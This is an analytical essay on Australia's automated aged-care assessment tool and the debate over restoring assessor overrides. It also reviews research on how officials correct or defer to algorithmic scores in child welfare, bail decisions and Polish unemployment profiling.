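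One technical criticism is that the 11 clinical tests each have an error rate, and these compound when a tool combines the tests, according to an expert critique in Aged Care Insite's *New aged care algorithm under investigation by ombudsman*. If each test were right 95% of the time and the errors were independent, all 11 would be right for only 57% of people (0.95 to the power of 11). The real effect is probably smaller, because few people need every test and many errors would not change the level.

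Both sides call a level "wrong" whether it needs correcting because an assessor ticked the wrong box or follows the Rules but is too low for the person's condition. Hal Swerissen, an emeritus professor of public health, welcomed standard assessments but told SBS News that errors were inevitable and that assessors should be able to override them. The override he describes would cover both cases.

### What the requests for review reveal

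A person who disagrees with their level can ask the department for an internal review within 28 days of receiving the decision. The first reviews were slow. In a statement published by The Mallee (2026), the opposition MP Anne Webster said the department had received 414 requests by 23 January 2026 and resolved two. The table combines her figures with those from the April hearing and from Liao.

| Date | Requests since 1 November 2025 | Finalised | Decision changed |
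|---|---|---|---|
| 23 January 2026 | 414 | 2 | Not given |
| April 2026 | About 800 | 181 | 24 |
| Early June 2026 | 989 | 606 | 132 |

SBS News dates the 989 requests to March, which is hard to reconcile with the figure of about 800 given to the Senate in April. For the whole of 2024–25, under the old system, Liao reports 170 requests and SBS News reports 178.

The increase is large on either count. Assessors completed 524,000 assessments in 2024–25, according to GEN Aged Care Data's *Assessments for aged care*, so about three in every 10,000 led to a request for review. If assessors worked at the same pace in late 2025 as in the first half of 2026, the 989 requests come to about 33 in every 10,000, roughly ten times the old rate. Publicity probably accounts for some of the increase, and people had less reason to ask for a review when an assessor could still use judgement.

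Reviewers affirmed the decision in 92 of the 606 finalised requests and varied or set it aside in 132. Applicants withdrew another 215, and the department found that 102 had no legal standing. The remaining 65 are unexplained. The 132 changed decisions make up 22% of all finalised requests, but 59% of the 224 in which a reviewer is known to have affirmed or changed the decision. If all 65 unexplained requests were also affirmations, the second figure would fall to 46%.

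So when reviewers reached a decision, they changed the original assessment about half the time. This rate is high, although people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review and persist with it. It does not measure how often the tool is wrong for the many thousands who never asked.

It also leaves out most of the problem that critics describe, because a reviewer works under the same section 81-10 as the assessor. An assessor might record that a man manages his own medicines when in fact his son sorts the pills and reminds him to take them. The reviewer can correct that answer and run the algorithm again, and can also order a memory test that the assessor skipped. But if the answers are accurate and the level is still too low for the man's condition, the reviewer has to affirm it. People whom the algorithm fits badly would mostly be among the 92 affirmed cases, where they look the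 same as people who had no grounds for complaint.

Merits review by the Administrative Review Tribunal has the same limit, but it does offer a way around delay. For many aged-care decisions, if an internal review is not finished within 90 days, the law treats it as having confirmed the original decision, and the person can then go to the tribunal. A government bill would end this automatic confirmation for a long list of decisions but keep the right to apply to the tribunal after 90 days. National Seniors Australia warned in its submission on the bill, *Aged Care Legislation Amendment (Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Aged Care Commissioner* (2026), that people who kept waiting for the internal review could face an open-ended delay.

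### The pressure to restore an override

Concern about the assessment system began before the override was withdrawn. A Senate committee urged the Inspector-General of Aged Care to consider an urgent review of the system (Parliament of Australia, *Aged care service delivery*). By July 2026, the inspector-general's *Submission to the Support at Home Program Senate Inquiry* (2026) had listed flaws in the assessment tool among the features that may undermine Support at Home.

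The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, began an inquiry in April. In the Australian Human Rights Commission's *Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments* (2026), the human rights and age discrimination commissioners welcomed the inquiry and called for human oversight and accessible review. MND Australia argued in *Ombudsman probe must go further on Aged Care algorithm* (2026) that the inquiry was too narrow, because an investigation of complaints could miss the central issue, the algorithm itself.

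In June the government made two changes. One was to announce a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease, in effect a new rule for a group the tool had served badly. A rule makes sense here because a diagnosis is easy to check, but it doesn't help people with other rare illnesses who decline just as fast.

The second change let assessors edit their answers after finalising an assessment. Previously the software locked finalised assessments, and a delegate who later noticed an error had 42 days from the decision to request a correction. From 29 June a delegate could send the assessment back before making a final decision. The assessor then corrected or updated the answers, the algorithm ran again, and the delegate saw the old and new results side by side, according to The Medical Republic's *IAT ‘fix’ labelled workaround as DoHDA adds post-assessment editing*. Kathy Eagar, a professor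 and prominent critic of the tool, called this "a potential workaround" that spared the department from admitting a problem.

Her criticism is fair about exceptions. Fixing a wrong answer before the decision goes out is still clearly better than asking an 85-year-old to apply for a review. However, displaying both results tempts an assessor who cannot change the level to adjust the answers until it looks right, which the Dutch student grants clerks could also do. The file would then describe the person less accurately, and the department would have no sign that the algorithm had failed.

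On 2 July the Senate passed a bill, sponsored by the Greens, the Coalition and Pocock, to restore the override (Australian Greens, *Labor’s failed aged care reforms cop another whack from the Senate*, 2026). It would let a qualified assessor change the result if they believed the tool had underestimated someone's needs or priority. Decision notices would have to explain how the tool had been used, and anyone assessed since 1 November 2025 could ask for a reassessment if they believed the algorithm had assessed them wrongly.

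Labor voted against the bill and had enough votes to block it in the House of Representatives. On the day of the Senate vote, Rae conceded that there would be a way to review decisions in extenuating circumstances. Liao describes an escalation pathway for complex cases in which assessors can change the inputs, but the algorithm still determines the funding. This plan was narrower than the power to overrule the tool that Brown reported in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm*. The Labor senator Anita Green said that a "broader, unfettered discretion" might not achieve what the bill's sponsors wanted. Aged Care Insite reported that in August the opposition accused the government of gagging debate on the issue in the House.

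In a report on 26 October, the Ombudsman found that the department had administered the assessment system unreasonably. According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman found that existing law gave assessors no authority to replace the tool's decisions, even when they judged a result clinically inappropriate. The Ombudsman also found that the public could not tell how answers produced results, and that the department had not complied with two Robodebt Royal Commission recommendations on automated decisions. The department had published information about the classification algorithm on 6 October, but the Ombudsman said it was not yet clear whether outside experts could use that information to reproduce a result.

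The investigation's findings support the critics on law and transparency, but it did not test whether the levels were clinically correct or establish how often people got a wrong one. The Ombudsman also noted that the trials and consultations the department cited involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation.

The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let delegates substitute their own decision for a result that was clinically inappropriate or not in the older person's best interests. A delegate would have to prove clinical inappropriateness, but the best-interests ground is very wide because more funding is in almost any applicant's interests. The department "noted" the recommendation without committing to act on it, and pointed to its escalation process.

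A Senate committee issued an interim report in November. The government expects the route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027. It has also announced an independent review of how the tool sets levels and priorities, and expects to publish the review's report in the first half of 2027.

### Four remedies for one applicant

An invented case shows how the remedies differ. Doreen is 84, lives alone and has Parkinson's disease. She tells the assessor by telephone that she showers without help, although a neighbour helps her every day. Because of this wrong answer, the algorithm puts her on level 3 instead of level 4. Her symptoms also vary. She walks unaided most mornings, but on some afternoons she cannot get out of her chair. Suppose the questionnaire does not ask about this variation, so the assessor describes it in the notes. The assessor thinks Doreen needs level 6.

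| Remedy | Doreen's level | Who else benefits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editing the answers | 4 | People with wrong or missing answers | No use when the answers are right |
| Escalation | 4, or 6 if the reviewer may set the level | People whose cases count as exceptional | Delay, and unclear powers |
| Full override | 6 | People whose assessor sees the problem | Uneven use and higher cost |
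| Rewriting the algorithm | 6, but later | Everyone whose symptoms vary in this way | No help with the next unforeseen case |

Correcting the answer about the shower puts Doreen at level 4. An assessor might get her to level 6 by recording her worst afternoon as her normal condition. Whether that record would be false depends on the manual's rules for symptoms that come and go, so the assessor may have some discretion even here. Another assessor could honestly record her condition in the mornings as normal instead.

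Whether escalation would help Doreen depends on details that were still unsettled in July, when advocates responded to the plan, including how someone could appeal. If the reviewer can only send the answers back through the algorithm, she stays on level 4. If the reviewer can choose a level, her case must still count as exceptional, which it may not, because many people have Parkinson's disease. She would be better served by a test of whether the level fits the person than by one that requires her case to be unusual.

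With a full override, the assessor who knows her case could put her on level 6 straight away. Another assessor might not do the same for an applicant with the same symptoms, which would bring back the inconsistency the government wanted to end. The cost depends mostly on how often assessors use the power. If each override added a hypothetical A$10,000 a year, overriding 1% of the 60,709 approvals in the March quarter would cost about A$6 million a year. Overriding 20% would cost about A$121 million, and every later quarter's approvals would add to that. The Senate's bill was about underestimated needs, so savings from lower levels would not offset these amounts. A government worried about the cost could require written reasons, limit most overrides to one level, and have a second clinician check a sample.

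Rewriting the algorithm would help the most people, including those whose assessors would never have used an override. The designers could add a question about how much a person's abilities vary and estimate its weight from new data, but this would take months of testing, and Doreen needs help now. The department might be able to change the equations in the third layer faster than the other two layers because those equations are not in the Rules. Their absence from the Rules also makes it harder for the public to notice a change for the worse.

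The remedies would work best together, with editing to correct wrong answers, an override for people like Doreen while the rule remains unsuitable, and a new rule once assessors have made enough overrides for the same reason. The department has no such record of reasons because the override for ongoing care ended in November 2025, but it does have the assessors' notes. The independent reviewers could read a random sample of these, including notes on people who never complained, and count how often an assessor described a serious need that the level does not reflect.

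## How well officials correct automated results

The bill Australia's Senate passed in July 2026 relies on assessors being able to tell when the tool has underestimated an older person's needs. Most laws that put a person alongside an automated system rely on a similar ability to spot its errors. Researchers have tested this ability in experiments with mock decisions and by studying the records of child-protection offices and bail courts. Their results differ widely.

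### The case against relying on human oversight

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty-three were laws or bills, eight were official guidance, and the other ten concerned American risk assessment tools used in criminal justice and child welfare.

Twenty of the documents restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven ask for "meaningful" human involvement. Green thinks all these approaches fail. An agency can get around a ban on solely automated decisions by having somebody approve each result without reading the file. Real discretion doesn't help much if officials can't tell good results from bad ones, and he concludes that people usually can't. In London, for example, police who used live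 facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they actually were.

Documents that call for meaningful involvement generally describe it as oversight by someone who understands the system, weighs all the evidence and is free to disagree. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust an algorithm's advice more, even when the advice was wrong. In other research, people still relied too heavily on algorithms after training and explicit instructions to check.

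Psychologists use the term automation bias for the tendency to follow a system's output even when other evidence shows it is wrong. An official who overlooks Anna's duplicated payslip because the system raised no alert makes an error of omission. An official who stops her payments because the system flagged her for fraud, despite bank statements that clear her, makes an error of commission. People also make the opposite mistake, called algorithm aversion, when they reject a system's correct advice.

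Green also argues that the job itself is difficult. Agencies usually adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, and then ask the same staff to catch its mistakes. The argument is strong for predictions, such as whether a child will come to harm, but weaker for Anna's payslip, because nobody needs forecasting skill to see that an employer has reported the same month twice.

Green's other main objection is that oversight protects the wrong people. Police in Detroit arrested an innocent Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed a sloppy investigation, and the detective and a commanding officer were disciplined. Yet the chief had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the chief and the technology companies, who chose to put such a system into use, more responsible than the officers.

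A promise of oversight can also make a doubtful system look acceptable. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score in sentencing as long as it did not determine the sentence. The court upheld the defendant's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it changes some sentences, and that it must then be good enough for that purpose.

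He would require an agency to justify the whole arrangement in a written report before using it. He does not want agencies to remove the human and let the software decide. He would rule out some uses altogether, including facial recognition by the police. For the rest, the agency would have to show how much discretion the decision needs and how well the algorithm has performed in open tests. Software could do most of the work where a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy. People should decide alone where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is unreliable. They should also decide alone in mixed cases, unless experiments show that the software improves their decisions.

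The agency would run those experiments first with members of the public and then with the officials who would use the system. It would publish the report and could not start using the system until the public or an elected body approved. One of Green's models is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where a 2018 ordinance requires city departments to get the council's approval before they use surveillance technology.

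Green proposes that governments assume oversight fails unless the agency proves otherwise. This puts the burden of proof on the agency, which holds the data. The proposal would make sense even if Green reads the evidence too pessimistically, since an agency with capable officials could pass the test. He acknowledges one clear exception to his pessimistic reading, an American county where child-welfare staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

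### Experiments with mock decisions

Three experiments by Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, reported in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making*, found no sign of automation bias, which should have appeared if it were as general as Green suggests. Each experiment had between 605 and 1,345 participants, who read a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. Participants were no more inclined to follow the algorithm than the expert.

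The second experiment also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. This is selective adherence, or following advice mainly when it matches what one already believes. The effect was about as strong with a human expert's advice as with an algorithm's, so the software did not create the prejudice, although its advice gave people an apparently neutral reason to act on it.

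The first two experiments used members of the public. The third used 1,345 civil servants, who showed no selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that a recent Dutch scandal over childcare benefits, which involved a discriminatory algorithm, had made officials more alert. If so, the effect may wear off. Civil servants may also differ from the public in other ways, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

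In the experiment described in *‘Just like I thought’*, Dutch police officers used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations more when these matched their own intuition, and explanations of the advice made no difference. Officers like these would probably reject a fair recommendation that conflicted with a prejudice as readily as a bad one that conflicted with sound judgement.

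In a European Commission Joint Research Centre study of prejudice, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some received advice from a system designed to be fair, and others from one that discriminated. Participants followed the advice in 55% of cases with either system. The fair system reduced gender bias but not nationality bias.

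The European Commission's own account (EU Policy Lab, 2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination. The professionals in the study followed the systems only 55% of the time, but they did not disagree more with the discriminatory one. This is unsurprising, because discrimination is a pattern across many files and each decision concerns only a few people. However, the professionals were not public officials, and their decisions had no consequences for real applicants.

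*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a more recent experiment in which 1,592 members of the general public followed incorrect advice in 9% of trials, while cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted incorrect advice. The percentages would be different in a benefits office, since they depend on how often the advice is wrong and how hard the errors are to see. But the result suggests that frequent overrides are not necessarily a sign of good judgement.

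### Wrong scores in Allegheny County

The county Green mentions is Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Staff at its child-welfare hotline take reports of abuse and neglect and decide which families to investigate. Since August 2016 the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given staff a score from 1 to 20. The first version used county records to predict whether a child would enter foster care and whether someone would report the child again. If the foster-care score was 18 or more, the tool labelled an investigation mandatory, and staff needed a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

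For more than a year, a technical fault made some of the scores wrong because certain database queries returned zero instead of a family's history. The county disclosed the fault, and De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) used it in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* to study how staff respond to errors. In data on 11,802 calls where staff could choose whether to investigate, they recalculated the scores and compared them with those staff had seen.

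Staff paid attention to the tool but did not always follow it. Before it was introduced, they investigated 58% of the families whose recalculated score would have made an investigation mandatory, and afterwards they investigated 71%. When they saw a score between 11 and 15, they investigated nearly 60% of families whose true score was higher and around 30% of the rest. They investigated families who should have had the mandatory label about as often as those who had it, even when the foster-care score was more than 12 points too low.

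The staff were less good at noticing scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families labelled mandatory and 57% of those given the label by mistake. For scores below the top range, overestimates made little difference to what staff did. Although some of the wrongly labelled families may have needed an investigation anyway, since many of the errors were small, the staff protected children from the algorithm's omissions better than they protected families from unnecessary investigations.

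De-Arteaga and colleagues give several likely reasons for the staff's success. Staff had heard or read the allegation, and they could open the county's records and see the history that the tool had missed. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. The tool showed a score without an explanation. An explanation might have exposed the fault, or it might have led staff to think they did not need to check the records. A language model that writes fluent reasons for each result could have either effect.

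If officials learned to correct scores by working without the tool, an agency could lose that skill through ordinary staff turnover. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making*, a study of child-abuse hotline screening, found that less experienced workers followed the risk scores more closely than senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool arrived. Following a good score more closely may improve decisions, but it becomes dangerous when the score is wrong and nobody in the office remembers how to decide without it.

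### Racial disparities in the same county

Even a correctly calculated score can reflect unequal treatment in the records behind it. *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues, 2022) compared what Allegheny staff did with what would have happened if the county had investigated every child with a score of 15 or more, and found that staff had halved the gap between Black and white children. The county then supplied corrected data, and *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeated the calculations.

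| Who decides | Black children investigated | White children investigated | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff, before the tool | 50.5% | 42.7% | 7.8 points |
| Tool alone (hypothetical) | 67.9% | 50.0% | 17.9 points |
| Staff using the tool | 50.2% | 43.1% | 7.1 points |

The staff's decisions were far less unequal than the tool's would have been alone. However, the gap between groups was almost as small before the tool arrived, so the figures are much stronger evidence for keeping the staff than for adding the tool. A smaller gap is also not necessarily fairer. If children in one group are in greater danger, investigating every group at the same rate would leave some of those children unprotected.

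Cheng and colleagues observed and interviewed nine caseworkers and four supervisors in 2021 to find out how staff had reduced the gap. Many said the tool scored families who relied on public services too high because the county had more records about them. Black families in the area were more likely to have such records, so correcting for the high scores narrowed the gap even when staff did not consider race. Five caseworkers also said they allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. The interviews took place at least three years after the decisions in the data, when the county was using a newer version of the tool, so they can only suggest how staff made those decisions.

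The team also tried to measure accuracy. They counted a decision to investigate as accurate if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months, and a decision not to investigate as accurate if neither happened. In the original data, the tool alone would have been right for 51.0% of children and staff were right for 46.5%. In the corrected data, the figures were 48.4% for the tool and 50.4% for staff. Stapleton and colleagues no longer think the data can show which was more accurate.

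### A randomised trial in child protection

Hospital records are a better test because child-welfare staff do not create them. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial in another American county with a sample of 4,681. Teams of about five workers met each weekday morning to decide which reported families to investigate. For randomly selected families, the teams could consult a score, also from 1 to 20, for the risk that a child would enter foster care. They consulted it in at least 73% of those decisions and were free to ignore it.

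Children in the group with the tool had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injury, and most of the gains came from complicated reports. The teams did not investigate more families overall or simply shift investigations to those with the highest scores. Notes from the meetings suggest that with the family's history already summarized in a score, teams paid more attention to what the score left out, such as who lived in the home and whether anything had recently changed.

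The trial compared workers who had the tool with workers who did not, so it is strong evidence that the tool helped the workers. Whether the workers improved on the tool's own decisions is less certain, because the county could not legally let the tool decide alone, and Grimon and Mills had to estimate what would have happened if it had. By their estimates, workers with the tool would probably have done better than the tool alone on both harm and equality. Workers with the tool also investigated fewer Black children with low scores, without a detectable increase in harm, but Black children made up only 4% of the sample.

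### Judges who override bail recommendations

Judges in one American city were much worse at correcting an algorithm's recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), later published in the Review of Economic Studies, covers 37,855 bail cases that came before 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. In each case an algorithm recommended whether to release or detain the defendant until trial. Judges overrode 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

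A judge might override the algorithm simply because she is more lenient, which would be a difference in values and not in skill. The researchers therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same rate of release. They calculated

Δ = M_judge − M_algorithm,

where M is the share of released defendants who miss a court date or are arrested again. Take an invented judge who releases 1,000 of 1,200 defendants, 180 of whom then do one of these things. If 156 of the 1,000 defendants whom the algorithm ranks as safest would have done so, Δ is 18.0% minus 15.6%, or 2.4 percentage points. The judge has released as many people as the algorithm would have, but has chosen them less well.

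Nobody can observe how a detained person would have behaved if released. The court assigned defendants arrested at a similar time and place to judges more or less at random, so different judges saw similar groups. If one judge released almost everybody with a low score, her cases show roughly how all low-scoring defendants would behave if released. Angelova and colleagues extrapolated from the pattern across judges to estimate what the rate of misconduct would be if everyone at each level of risk were released.

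Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points higher under the judges than under the algorithm, an increase of about 15%. An estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and nearly 70% did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random. The remaining 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The best judges resembled the others in age, politics and years of experience, although far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. They overrode the algorithm about as often and for defendants who seemed similar. The two groups differed in how they used facts the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the best judges gave more weight to mental health, drug problems and money, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. Weaker judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing that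 someone else had been arrested for a violent crime while on release.

Limiting overrides to the best judges is difficult because it is hard to identify them. The researchers could estimate what share of judges beat the algorithm, but their estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to reliably identify most of those who did, even with an average of about 610 cases per judge and a clear record of who missed court or was arrested. A benefits agency seldom has such a clear outcome for each official's decisions.

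Judges may also follow a recommendation because it protects them from blame. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received a recommendation in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. Albright argues that this happens because a judge who releases someone on the algorithm's advice takes less of the blame if the release goes wrong.

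Public pressure had a similar effect on judges in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024). Judges who faced a competitive election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants, then returned to their usual rate soon after the vote. Misconduct rates hardly changed. Agreement with a system can therefore rise or fall for reasons unrelated to whether the system is right.

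### Why the results conflict

The table compares the main studies by what people knew beyond the system's own data and how the researchers judged their decisions.

| Study | Extra information | Test of a good decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De-Arteaga and colleagues | The allegation and full county records | Agreement with the recalculated score | Staff caught many scores that were too low, and fewer that were too high |
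| Stapleton and colleagues | The same | Racial gap; later foster care or reports | Smaller gap than the tool alone; accuracy unclear |
| Grimon and Mills | The allegation, records and a team discussion | Hospital admissions | Fewer injuries with the tool |
| Angelova and colleagues | Charge details and personal circumstances in a written report | Missed court dates and new arrests | Most judges did worse than the algorithm |
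| Gaudeul and colleagues | Little beyond the mock applications | Discrimination | People did not stop a biased system |

Officials did best when they had important facts the software lacked. Allegheny hotline workers had the allegation itself, which the tool did not properly take into account. In the bail court, judges usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes, and they rarely questioned the defendant. Much of the report repeated facts the algorithm had already used. But extra information is not enough, since the same kind of report helped a few judges and misled many others.

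Child-welfare staff also had colleagues to consult, while each bail judge decided alone. Allegheny caseworkers passed their recommendations to a supervisor and often discussed difficult reports over the cubicle walls. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, the tool improved equality more when teams were larger. Workload and management pressure probably matter too, but these studies were not designed to measure them.

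Feedback might explain some of the remaining difference. A bail judge can learn that a released defendant was arrested again, but never learns that a detained one would have stayed out of trouble. This teaches judges to fear releasing the wrong person more than detaining someone needlessly. Hotline staff sometimes see the results of earlier decisions when a family is reported again. One Allegheny caseworker described a family the office had just investigated, finding that the parents were providing well. When an anonymous caller repeated the complaint, the tool again rated the family as high risk, but the caseworker knew better from the earlier investigation. None of these studies gave some officials better feedback than others, so its effect on overrides is still a plausible guess.

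Whether an official's decision counts as correct can depend on the measure used. Cheng and colleagues watched a caseworker handle a report about a child who was already in custody. The family had a long history with public services and the tool gave a score of 20, but the caseworker wanted to close the report because there was no point in investigating. Closing it would be a mistake if decisions are judged by agreement with the score. Under the later-events test, it would be accurate if the child did not enter foster care and nobody reported the family again soon. A supervisor would probably call it obviously right.

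The measures can also depend on the decision itself. An investigation makes foster care more likely, because investigators can remove a child whom nobody would otherwise have visited. An agency that counts removals as proof that it investigated the right families will find some proof whichever families it investigates. Hospital admissions mostly avoid this problem, but few decisions about benefits or permits have an outcome as independent of the decision.

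### Corrections and exceptions

Almost all of this research is about correction, meaning whether people notice a miscalculated score, reject a bad prediction or resist a biased recommendation. Someone good at this would find Anna's duplicated payslip, but would not necessarily make sensible decisions about her back pay.

The bail research cannot settle that question because the law allows judges in that city to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or be arrested. If a judge releases a risky defendant out of concern for his children, and he then misses a hearing, the release counts as an error. Under a hardship clause, the children might be exactly what an official should consider. The 90% figure therefore does not show that nine officials in ten would misuse such a clause.

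The mandatory label in Allegheny comes closest to a rule with exceptions. The county's policy was to investigate any family above the cut-off unless a supervisor agreed not to. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, staff did not investigate 34% of the labelled families. Some of those labels were wrong, but staff also overrode many that the tool had calculated correctly. This shows that officials will use a power to make exceptions even when they need approval. It does not establish that they chose the right families, which would require knowing what an investigation would have achieved in each case.

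Grimon and Mills report more encouraging results, which suggest that workers considered whether an investigation would help a child as well as how high the risk was. An official who applies a hardship clause has to reason in a similar way, from the purpose of the rule. But the workers had no fixed rule to depart from, and they had a professional background in child welfare. A benefits clerk may have no comparable background in hardship cases.

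Selective adherence is a greater danger when officials consider exceptions than when they correct errors, because records alone seldom show whether a rule is unreasonably harsh. An unsympathetic official can then easily treat the system's refusal as a reason to consider the request no further. Ben could be refused an exception that Anna is granted, even though both officials sincerely believe they have used their own judgement.

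Researchers could test how well officials make exceptions by giving them a hardship clause and a set of files in which the system had applied the rule correctly. Some files would describe circumstances the rule was never meant to cover, and others would contain only a moving letter. A panel would agree beforehand which requests deserved to succeed, and the researchers would vary the claimants' names and the system's recommendation. They could then measure how often officials granted deserving and undeserving requests, and whether the claimant's name affected the decision.

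## Working conditions that let officials use their judgement

An official may leave an automated result unchanged despite having the legal power to change it and the skill to see that it is wrong. This happened in Polish job centres between 2014 and 2019. Software sorted unemployed people into three groups with different rights to assistance, and the counsellor who interviewed a person could move them to another group. According to early ministry figures, counsellors did so in 0.58% of cases.

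### Unemployment profiling in Poland

The three groups were called profiles. Profile I was for people most likely to find work, who could get less help than those in profile II. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of services. Profile III, for people with the poorest prospects, contained about a third of the unemployed. Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that people in this group had no access to the regular programmes, and that job centres seldom ran the special ones meant for them.

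The software calculated the profile from the answers to 24 questions. Eight answers, such as age and education, came from existing records. The counsellor asked the other 16 questions aloud and ticked the answers on a fixed list. The ministry advised counsellors to keep the list hidden in case people tried to outsmart the system. Each answer earned points, and the ministry set the formula in advance to put about 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of profiles I and III, although profile III turned out larger. *Are the algorithms misleading?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) found that the data were unreliable and that the designers had misapplied a psychometric model. Counsellors therefore had good reason to disagree with some of the results.

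A counsellor who disagreed with a profile could choose a different one. The change might correct a mistake, if the person had misunderstood a question, or come close to making an exception, if the answers were accurate but the profile did not suit the person. No law set out how answers led to a profile, so formally counsellors had a great deal of freedom. But they had to type a justification for any change, and they saw a green warning that the system recorded every change.

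Nearly half of the counsellors overruled the software at least once, but they did so in only 0.58% of cases, or about one in 170. By another count, the share was higher but still below 4%. These low figures are not reassuring, because counsellors were reluctant to overrule the software even though they were critical of it, as Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) found in *When a Human Says “No” to a Computer*.

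### Time, written reasons and targets

In 2014 Polish job centres had an average of 234 unemployed people for each counsellor. Interviews that December lasted 5.2 minutes on average, or about 20 seconds for each question the counsellor had to ask. One short-staffed office saw 60 to 70 people a day for about seven minutes each. Sixty-five such interviews take more than seven and a half hours, which leaves almost no time for anything else. Accepting the software's profile took no extra time, but if it took five minutes to write a justification for changing one, a counsellor who changed ten in a day would lose the time for seven interviews.

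Short interviews also make it harder to discover that a result is wrong. One question was what people were ready to do to improve their chances of work, and the possible answers included moving abroad. Many people would go only if the pay was high enough, so the counsellor had to decide quickly whether that counted as a yes. Counsellors sometimes skipped a question because they thought they already knew the answer. Many interviews took place in shared offices, where a person might not want to mention an illness.

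Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska identify the written justification as one reason counsellors made few changes. It took time to write and the ministry could inspect it, while counsellors who agreed with the software did not have to write one.

Targets affected which people got exceptions. Job centres with better employment figures received extra money for staff bonuses, and Flaszyńska (2020) writes that poorly paid staff often thought of the bonus as a fourteenth month's salary. The law allowed job centres to give people in profile I some of the help reserved for profile II "in exceptional cases". A senior manager told Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska that "you have to pick raisins and invest in them", explaining that staff gave training to motivated people who would probably find work because this raised the office's figures.

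Staff in that office used this lawful power to make exceptions for people who needed help least, while some people in profile III saw a counsellor only twice a year. The manager described just one office, but an evaluation of the reform also found that staff favoured the more promising candidates. Giving officials more discretion under targets like these could leave people in hardship worse off, since they would compete for the same places with people who improve the figures.

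### How the Polish scheme ended

People could not appeal against their profile. Poland's Ombudsman challenged the scheme before the Constitutional Tribunal (2018), arguing among other things that the law gave people no adequate way to contest a profile. On 6 June 2018 the Tribunal found the scheme unconstitutional because a ministerial regulation, rather than the statute, specified which personal data job centres could use. It also notified parliament and the minister of gaps in the procedure for setting a profile.

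The government decided to end profiling after five years, although Parliament could have answered the data-protection ruling by moving the list of data into the statute. Flaszyńska attributes the decision mainly to the ruling and to an evaluation in job centres, while AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* also mentions pressure from campaigners. An explanatory note to the amending bill, published by the Sejm, the lower house of parliament, still said that the counsellor took the final decision. This was legally true, but the note left out how rarely a counsellor's decision differed from the software's.

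### Fear of blame

The Polish software recorded every counsellor who changed a profile, but its records did not distinguish counsellors who accepted a bad profile from those who accepted a good one. This gave counsellors who worried about criticism a good reason to agree with the system. Australia's health department created a similar risk when it monitored how often home-care assessors used their override button.

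In child protection, fear of blame can make officials act on a high risk score but disregard a low one. Snow (2021), in *From satisficing to artificing*, interviewed 13 child-welfare practitioners in the United States and the United Kingdom about tools that flag children at risk. One said that even five flags would not guide her decision. But when Snow described a child with a high-risk result whom she had met and had no concerns about, the practitioner said she would investigate immediately because five flags were "very significant". Snow suspects that the practitioner was avoiding risk more than trusting the tool. None of the 13 described setting aside their own concerns about a child because the score was low.

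Child protection officials may feel pressure to investigate, because a child's death often makes the news and an unnecessary investigation seldom does. Benefits officials may instead feel pressure to refuse payments, because auditors look for money that should not have been paid. An agency that wants officials to make exceptions has to consider which mistakes they expect to be held responsible for.

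### Understanding the tool and the file

Nine of Snow's 13 practitioners combined the tool's advice with their own judgement, five ignored the advice and one deferred to it. Two people are counted twice because they behaved differently in different situations. Snow calls the combination "artificing", after the economist Herbert Simon's "satisficing", which means settling for a decision that is good enough given limited time and information. A surprising score prompted some to go back through the file and others to talk to a family earlier.

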